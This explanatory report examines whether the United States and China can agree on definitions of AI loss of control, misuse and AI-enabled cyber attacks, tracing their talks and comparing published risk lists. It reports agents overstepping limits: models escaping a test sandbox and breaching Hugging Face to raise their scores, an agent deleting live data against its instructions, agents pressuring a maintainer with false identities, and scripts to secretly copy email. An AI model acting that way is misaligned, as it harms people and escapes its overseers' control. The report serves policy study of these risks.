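# Can states agree on what the most serious AI dangers are? Defining loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and AI-enabled cyber attacks

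## What is a shared definition of an AI danger, and what is it for?

A shared definition of an AI danger is a description, accepted by two or more governments, of a harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its purpose is to ensure that their officials mean the same thing when they discuss that harm. Interest in such definitions grew in 2026, when the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, reopened official talks on AI. Three dangers come up repeatedly in those talks and in proposals by experts who follow them. The first is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The second is misuse of AI by non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without the lawful authority of any state, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The third is AI-enabled cyber attack, meaning an intrusion, disruption or theft in computer networks in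 which AI does a substantial part of the work.

### The dangers and the vocabulary around them

The usual example of loss of control dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to solve the test problems inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, they instead found a way onto the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets, to look for data that would raise their score.

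In a case of misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm and uses AI to help cause it, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon. This worry has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than US models do. An AI-enabled cyber attack could take down a country's banks, or its power and water supply. AI companies already rehearse for roughly that case, according to *ШІ-компанії готуються до масштабної катастрофи*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN of reporting by the US outlet Axios.

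These three dangers can overlap. Loss of control is a kind of cause, a non-state actor is a kind of culprit, and a cyber attack is a means, so one event can fall under all three headings. The Hugging Face breach fell under at least two. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA), makes a useful distinction between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of every kind). In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. An AI agent that is out of control can cause a cybersecurity incident, but it can also make an unauthorised payment or move a machine it should have left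 alone.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, with little human input. Agents do ordinary office work and can make mistakes in it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* mentions an agent that deleted a company's live data while trying to fix a problem, although its instructions forbade destructive commands. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer cannot recall it after release. Open-weight models are getting closer to the frontier in capability. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes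 the shock in Silicon Valley at how near the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came to the American frontier. The paper also sets out a programme for the talks, which is discussed below.

The next terms come from diplomacy. Arms control covers agreements by which states limit, reduce or ban weapons, or restrict how they use them. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without changing their arsenals. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Before then, according to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages home by handing them to a telegraph runner and relied on him to deliver them promptly. The American and Chinese navies also have a working measure of this kind. They met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how well each had followed their common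 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

Finally, Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. Participants can try out a definition without binding anyone to it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit such talks with preparing the ground for the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

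### Five things that "shared definition" can mean

Some people who call for common definitions want a common word, while others want a place on a common list of risks, a measurable threshold, a red line, or a trigger that obliges one government to notify another. Loss of control is a good test case because it can be defined in each of these ways, and each requires the parties to give up something different.

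The least two governments can share is a term, and even that has proved difficult for the United States and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said in September that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry still referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two sides' statements on human control are similar. Xi told Trump in November that AI must always remain under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites the Chinese state agency Xinhua. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to an account of his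 speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Agreement of this kind is very easy to reach, but it settles very little. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who counts the Hugging Face breach among the "significant loss of control events" that are already happening. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase. In her view, as quoted by Common Dreams, people who speak of "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function. She argued that the model was working on a task its makers had set, with access they had given it. Two governments could promise to prevent loss of control and then disagree, as these two experts do, about whether it had happened.

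To put a danger on a common list, the parties must accept that it exists, that it differs from related dangers and that it deserves official time. Xiao suggests that the dialogue borrow the scheme of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists. The scheme divides risks into three groups: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as the effects on employment. Loss of control belongs with the malfunctions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 already includes models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, so a common entry looks achievable. But the choice of heading matters, because governments will probably send engineers to discuss loss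 of control if they list it under malfunctions, and security services if they list it under cyber attacks.

A threshold is a measurable level of capability, harm or behaviour at which some duty begins, so it has to be precise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests run in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm from any of the runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these figures don't show how often commercial products misbehave. Ten of the runs would count as loss of control if the threshold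 were any unauthorised action in the outside world, but none would if it were actual harm.

The American definition falls between those two. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise the limits of its task or human oversight of it, whether or not anyone outside is affected. They leave a common severity scale to future work, so "significant" has no numerical threshold yet. Thresholds can also be based on what a model is able to do, before it has done anything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, has proposed checkpoints that would take effect when a model demonstrates specified dangerous capabilities. To use either kind of threshold, two rival states would have to agree on the same tests and trust each other's results.

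A red line moves the parties from measuring to forbidding, by naming a behaviour or use that must never occur. The closest Washington and Beijing have come is a November 2026 understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television after the leaders met (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and a phrase like "take part" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that one approved the whole system a year ago. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

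Loss of control is hard to cover with a red line because nobody orders it, and a state cannot sensibly promise that an accident will never happen. States could instead promise to prohibit whatever makes the accident likely, for instance by barring developers from running an agent that can copy its own parameters to outside computers. No government has proposed this illustrative rule, though US agencies advise companies to voluntarily restrict the channels that would allow such copying. A promise of this kind would require each government to restrain its own firms, which is where American resistance starts. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, approves of the talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up.

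The last meaning is a notification trigger, a description of events that obliges one government to tell another. The idea is familiar within a single country. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notice to a designated authority about an incident that qualifies. It is a strange thing to ask of rival governments. Suppose an AI agent being tested in California gets into the computers of a Chinese port. Officials in Washington would first have to hear about it from the company. A White House task force ordered companies on 10 October to report such cases at once, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The officials would then have to decide that the case qualified and tell Beijing something embarrassing that they might not yet understand. The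 governments would also need a rule for when the time limit for reporting starts, since an intrusion and its discovery can be days apart. The intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July.

The order of the ladder does not always hold. A government could find it easier to join a voluntary warning channel, of the kind logogram recommends in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, than to accept a strict red line. The trigger is at the top because it creates an obligation, and a state that has accepted it must give information to a rival when it would most like to keep quiet.

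### What the definitions are meant to do

The most basic purpose of a shared definition is to let officials know they are discussing the same thing, and a word and a list may be enough for that. MacCarthy and Schonander think experts in the two countries already share "a very general understanding" of harmful uses and their remedies, and now need to make it more precise.

It is harder to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Xiao worries that a false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like deliberate hostility to the other side, whose leaders would have little time or information to tell the difference. TRT Haber relays a CNN report that a US military AI system wrongly identified nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship, and that aircraft took off before officials caught the mistake. The account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but in such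 a case an observer in Beijing would have seen only the aircraft. A shared definition helps here if it directs attention to whether anyone ordered the action. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" only when neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, which is what the other government would want to know. Nobody is likely to have established this in the first few hours, but with a common definition the two sides can at least agree early on what they need to find out.

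Definitions also make a promise checkable. A promise to "keep AI under human control" is too vague for anyone to catch a state breaking it. States could check a promise to give notice whenever an agent enters a foreign network without being instructed to, because the victim may well find the agent independently. This happened in July, when Hugging Face detected and disclosed a breach before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. If the two companies had been in different countries that had made each other such a promise, the victim's government would have known that a notice was due and had not come.

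Shared definitions raise two questions. The first is whether states that distrust each other can agree on definitions of these three dangers, and if so, how far they can get from a shared term to an agreed trigger for action. The second is whether they must do this before they agree on anything else, and experts are divided on it. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists a way of defining urgent safety concerns among the first things the U.S.-China dialogue should produce, whereas Xiao thinks it is more practical to start by naming emergency contact points in each government and build from there.

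A shared definition is urgent in late 2026 because Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents, but EconoTimes found that, as of 17 November, no public document defined which incidents are reportable. The next day, OpenAI disclosed a case that would test any definition. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

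## What have the United States and China agreed about AI dangers so far?

The United States and China have jointly affirmed one sentence about an AI-related danger, and it concerns nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. Almost everything else described as agreement is one government's account of what its own leader or minister said, so it matters who is speaking in each text and which verb they use.

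### Geneva and the nuclear sentence, 2023 to 2024

The official exchanges began in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi in San Francisco. The two countries recognized that month that they needed formal talks about AI, according to Camp and Bachman (2025) in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the talks produced no joint statement, common project or rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both acknowledged that AI carries serious risks.

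The meeting produced little partly because the delegations were badly matched. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, and the agencies that usually handle technical AI policy only supported it. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety. In Geopolitechs's reading, China treated the meeting as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the make-up of the delegations and want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

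That explanation is probably incomplete, because better engineers would not have resolved the political dispute. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. In these talks, "misuse" was therefore an accusation against a state, and according to Geopolitechs it probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Two years later, officials on both sides were applying the idea to something else.

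Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a slightly more positive account of the Geneva talks in an article for Mint. He writes that they produced no significant results, but that the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed further work.

Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear sentence in Lima in November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Sullivan, it took more than a year to negotiate, so the work began well before Geneva. He says the delay arose partly because Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put Beijing visibly at odds with Moscow.

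This is an American negotiator's account, and his Chinese counterparts may remember it differently. But if Sullivan is right, the sentence took a year to agree because of distrust of the country proposing it and concern about a third country's reaction, not because of arguments over what "human control" means. That would be evidence against the view that missing definitions are the main obstacle to agreement, at least for a commitment this narrow.

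The agreement is also very narrow. The sentence does not mention AI, leaves "control" undefined and covers a single decision. Commentators have since overstated its scope. Camp and Bachman summarise it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems", which is much broader because such systems can include the sensors and software that warn of an attack. A government could keep the promise as written and still use an AI model to warn its president of incoming missiles.

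### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Little followed for a year and a half. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks, and the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power. Sullivan, by then a professor at Harvard, kept pressing for talks. His reasons included the risks that terrorists could use AI to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or develop new bioweapons, and that powerful AI systems could pursue aims their makers never intended.

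Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the official track. Before the visit, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides had narrowed the agenda to three specific risks, beginning with unexpected failures or loss of control. Officials' public statements afterwards were much vaguer. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. He spoke of human progress and the well-being of the international community, but named no danger.

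The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account comes from two television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribes. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to impose them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

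Bessent spoke of keeping groups from getting hold of a model, which is a stricter aim than keeping them from doing harm with one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can pursue this aim by guarding against theft and vetting its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model can do so only by not releasing it. Nothing in Guo's statement suggests that Beijing had accepted anything of the kind. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and would exclude open-source policy from it. That may well be the only way to hold the talks, but it would remove the most obvious means of achieving Bessent's aim.

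According to Asia Times, Reuters reported on 21 July that the two countries were preparing an official dialogue. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda of the September summit. A dispute over intellectual property followed on 8 September, when three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. China called the charge groundless.

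Twelve days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and could meet again in about two months, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The United States had also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how this would work. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes him describing the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

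### Two accounts of the September summit

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The Chinese embassy published an account of what Xi said, and Xinhua, the state news agency, published another, *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the following night. Lonergan quotes from the fact sheet and the embassy's account, and the passages on AI compare as follows.

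| | US fact sheet | Chinese embassy's account |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI's "risks and benefits" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | No mention |
| Dangers named | None | "misuse and abuse of AI" |
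| Human control | No mention | "AI must be kept under human control" |

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, but not on what the dangers are. Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, which commits neither to a view of what the risks are. Beyond that, the United States listed only arrangements, while China listed only dangers. The difference over the channel was soon settled, and CBS News reported on 26 September that both governments had announced it, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

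The Chinese texts present these points only as Xi's opinions. Xi tells Trump what the two countries can and should do, and the texts record no reply from Trump. The White House, by contrast, described things the two countries had agreed to do. The English versions of Xi's remarks also differ in strength. In the embassy's version, Xi says AI "must be kept" under human control, while in Xinhua's he says the two sides "should maintain" human control. These look like two translations of one remark, so the difference may not matter, though it would matter a good deal if the governments were negotiating a binding text.

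Lonergan thinks Xi's words on human control echo the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. In that sentence, two presidents affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's 2026 statement uses the same vocabulary, but it comes from one president and covers all of AI. Short of catastrophe, it is hard to think of an event that would clearly break this broader rule. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were out of their testers' control for some days before the testers contained them. Whether AI was "under human control" that month depends on whether the phrase covers each system at each moment or only the final outcome.

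"Misuse and abuse" is just as open to interpretation, because Xi did not say whose misuse he meant. By September 2026, an American official could take the phrase to mean misuse by the non-state actors Bessent had mentioned. A Chinese official could take it to mean a foreign government's use of AI for espionage or military pressure, which would direct the American complaint from Geneva back at the United States. Both could sincerely endorse the phrase while having different dangers in mind.

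No joint text settled such questions. A few hours before the fact sheet appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. After the fact sheet appeared, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan stresses that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, in which vague wording is a smaller fault than in a treaty.

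### The dispute over "super intelligence"

In the same fact sheet, the White House claims that the two sides agreed on the name "super intelligence". This is the closest the record comes to an agreed definition, but it's doubtful that China agreed to it. Chinese state media were still writing "AI" after the leaders met again in November. Trump later made a weaker claim, telling reporters on 20 November that Xi also likes the term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xi may have said something polite that the Americans recorded as consent, or he may have agreed that Washington could use its own word while Beijing kept the old one.

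For Trump, the change from "AI" to "SI" (superintelligence) is mostly a relabelling. On 14 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins". By 20 November it was "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But researchers already generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in a 22 November essay, doubting that humanity could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as VOA reports.

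The phrase "SI incidents" would cover the Hugging Face breach in the administration's sense, where SI means any AI, but no event so far would qualify in Wang's sense, because nobody has built the kind of system Wang means. A government that wanted to avoid an embarrassing notification could choose the narrower meaning and claim to be reading the words literally.

One line in a joint text would fix the dispute by stating that "SI" in the American version and "AI" in the Chinese version refer to the same systems. Each president could then keep using his preferred term. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua have already unofficially matched terms in this way in bilingual AI glossaries. The two governments have not published such a line, despite having a dialogue, a channel and three summits in one year. This suggests either that they care about the name itself or that nobody has yet had to apply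 it to a case.

### Speeches and spoken promises, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. According to Sputnik, he said he expected to exchange best practices with China for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described a direct channel for either side to promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

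By then the description of the incidents had changed twice. On 20 September the American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. The fact sheet five days later covered "SI incidents" of any kind, and in November they had to be serious. These descriptions cover different incidents. A leak of patients' records through a hospital's AI agent could be serious without threatening national security, while a brief, harmless intrusion into a military network might threaten national security without being serious. Bessent was probably speaking loosely, and some of these phrases reach the public through reporters' paraphrases. But no official text exists to show which version applies.

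Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website the same day, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to "guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September, he had spoken of "misuse and abuse" rather than "safety risks".

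In this account, Xinhua uses the word "agreed" about an action plan for what it calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, not about AI. The passage on AI is again Xi's advice, and the remarks it attributes to Trump concern bilateral relations and Taiwan. Some of the press read more into it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the leaders "pledged greater cooperation" on AI according to the Chinese readout, which is stronger than anything in the English text. The United States had not yet published its own account when that article appeared.

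The Americans instead announced the understanding on military decisions. Bessent described it in different ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

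Bessent's account of the promise narrows as he speaks, from any military decision to the launch of a major operation. Any military decision would include a drone's choice of a single target or the routing of a supply convoy. Generals and presidents already approve major operations, so a ban on launching one without a human would hardly constrain either army. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which was used in 2024. Bessent was answering questions live, and an interview shouldn't be read like a treaty, but no written version is available. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and Xinhua's account does not mention military uses of AI.

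On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia did issue a written declaration, which reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times. That wording was already familiar, which made it easy to sign. New language on military AI would have needed drafting, and the nuclear sentence took more than a year. The lack of a text therefore doesn't prove that Bessent invented the agreement. China has shared the worry since at least 2021, when it warned in a position paper, cited by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Still, Beijing has not confirmed the understanding in its own words, so it remains an American report of a conversation.

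Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". In May he had doubted that competitors could establish such guardrails. KJZZ found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Guardrails agreed by two governments might not count as globalist regulation, but he has not said so.

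The White House promised an exchange "by November 2026", but neither government appears to have published a record of one, unless the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange. On 17 November EconoTimes still listed the exchange as due, and public statements did not disclose who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

The table below lists what each government's officials have named in these exchanges, including the two military questions with the fullest record.

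| Danger | Named by the United States? | Named by China? | Defined in any joint text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Indirectly: Bessent on keeping human judgment in command (November 2026) | Indirectly: Xi on keeping AI under human control (September and November 2026) | No. The US term "control incident" comes from American guidance alone |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Yes: Bessent on keeping models from them (May 2026) | In part: Xi on "misuse and abuse", with no culprit named (September 2026) | No |
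| AI-enabled cyber attack | Only as a complaint: Bessent on "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (November 2026) | Not in Xinhua's accounts of the September and November meetings | No |
| AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes: Biden (November 2024) | Yes: Xi (November 2024) | The joint sentence identifies the decision but does not define "human control" |
| AI in other military decisions | Yes, orally: Bessent (November 2026) | In the position paper of 2021, but not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen | No |

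## Which dangers already appear on the lists drawn up by governments and scientists?

Loss of control, misuse and AI-enabled cyber attack appear, under varying names, on nearly every major list of AI dangers that governments and scientists have published since 2023. Washington and Beijing could therefore start from these lists, but the same heading often covers different events on different lists. The only lists with legal force come from California and the European Union, and neither can commit the American or the Chinese government.

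### Who drew up the lists, and whom they bind

The Bletchley Declaration is the only list compared here that both the United States and China signed. Governments adopted it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. It is a political statement that creates no legal duties. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the declaration's concerns about frontier AI as including misuse, issues of control, and cybersecurity risks. The United States and China had therefore accepted a text covering all three dangers almost three years before they agreed on an incident channel. The signatories did not have to share a forecast, though. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would play out, as The Logic reported.

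The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular survey of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The countries that nominated someone to its advisory panel include China but not the United States, although many American researchers and companies helped write or review the text. The report makes no policy recommendations and commits no government to its findings.

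The report sorts risks into three groups, a scheme Xiao wants the US-China dialogue to borrow. Malicious use covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, criminal content and manipulation. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the report has since dropped these topics to concentrate on dangers that arise at the frontier of AI.

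California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the most exact definition because it sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the largest of them must publish how they manage these risks.

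The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, requires signatories with the most powerful models to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyber offence, and harmful manipulation of people. Companies choose whether to sign, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on them either way, and following the code is one way to show that they comply.

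China's closest equivalent is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 prepared this third edition with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it, and secondary ones. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also asks whether self-improving AI might develop at a speed and in a direction that people can neither foresee nor control. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance, and that the binding rules are in separate measures for companies that offer generative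 AI to the public.

The American federal list is much shorter. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to a White House account carried by NDTV. Its members discussed no new laws or rules. The list is a work plan for officials and does not yet define its terms.

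Scientists and executives named several dangers when they briefed a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic named misuse, including for biological weapons, and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for meaningful human control. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July breach, thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. These were the speakers' own views, not a list the Council had endorsed.

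Governments and companies signed the most recent list in Paris on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. The signatories were the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The US Treasury secretary attended the talks, and the text remains open to new signatories, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The declaration contains no penalties,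 and CeSIA, a French safety group, complains that it lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An earlier statement, from the Paris summit of February 2025, is easy to confuse with this one. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported that China was among its 61 signatories, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The statement is hardly a risk list. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, describes a text mostly about economic opportunity, which the Americans still found too onerous and the British found too vague. Whether a government signed can therefore reveal very little about which dangers it recognizes.

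| List | Who drew it up | Does it bind anyone? | Loss of control | Misuse by non-state actors | AI-enabled cyber attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments, including the US and China | No | "Issues of control" | Misuse, with no culprit specified | Cybersecurity risks |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | One of four dangers that signatories must assess | Through CBRN weapons and cyber offence, whoever is responsible | One of the four, if large in scale |
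| California's SB 53 (2025) | State legislature | Yes, developers of frontier models | Evading the developer's or user's control, above the harm threshold | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, whoever receives it | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight, above the harm threshold |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Independent scientists, with advisers nominated by governments | No | A malfunction | Malicious use, including by groups linked to states | A kind of malicious use |
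| China's Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260, under the internet regulator | No, it is guidance | Self-improvement, deceiving evaluators, escaping test environments | The 2025 edition covers terrorists who seek knowledge of weapons | Automated attacks on a larger scale |
| Security Council briefings (September 2026) | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | No | Bengio and Amodei; Altman on human control | Bengio and Amodei on misuse, with no culprit specified | Delangue, on the breach at his company |
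| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | US officials | No | "Model control and accountability" | Implied by biosecurity and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | No | A risk from autonomy or misalignment | "Dangerous misuse", with no culprit specified | A kind of misuse |

### How good is the evidence of convergence?

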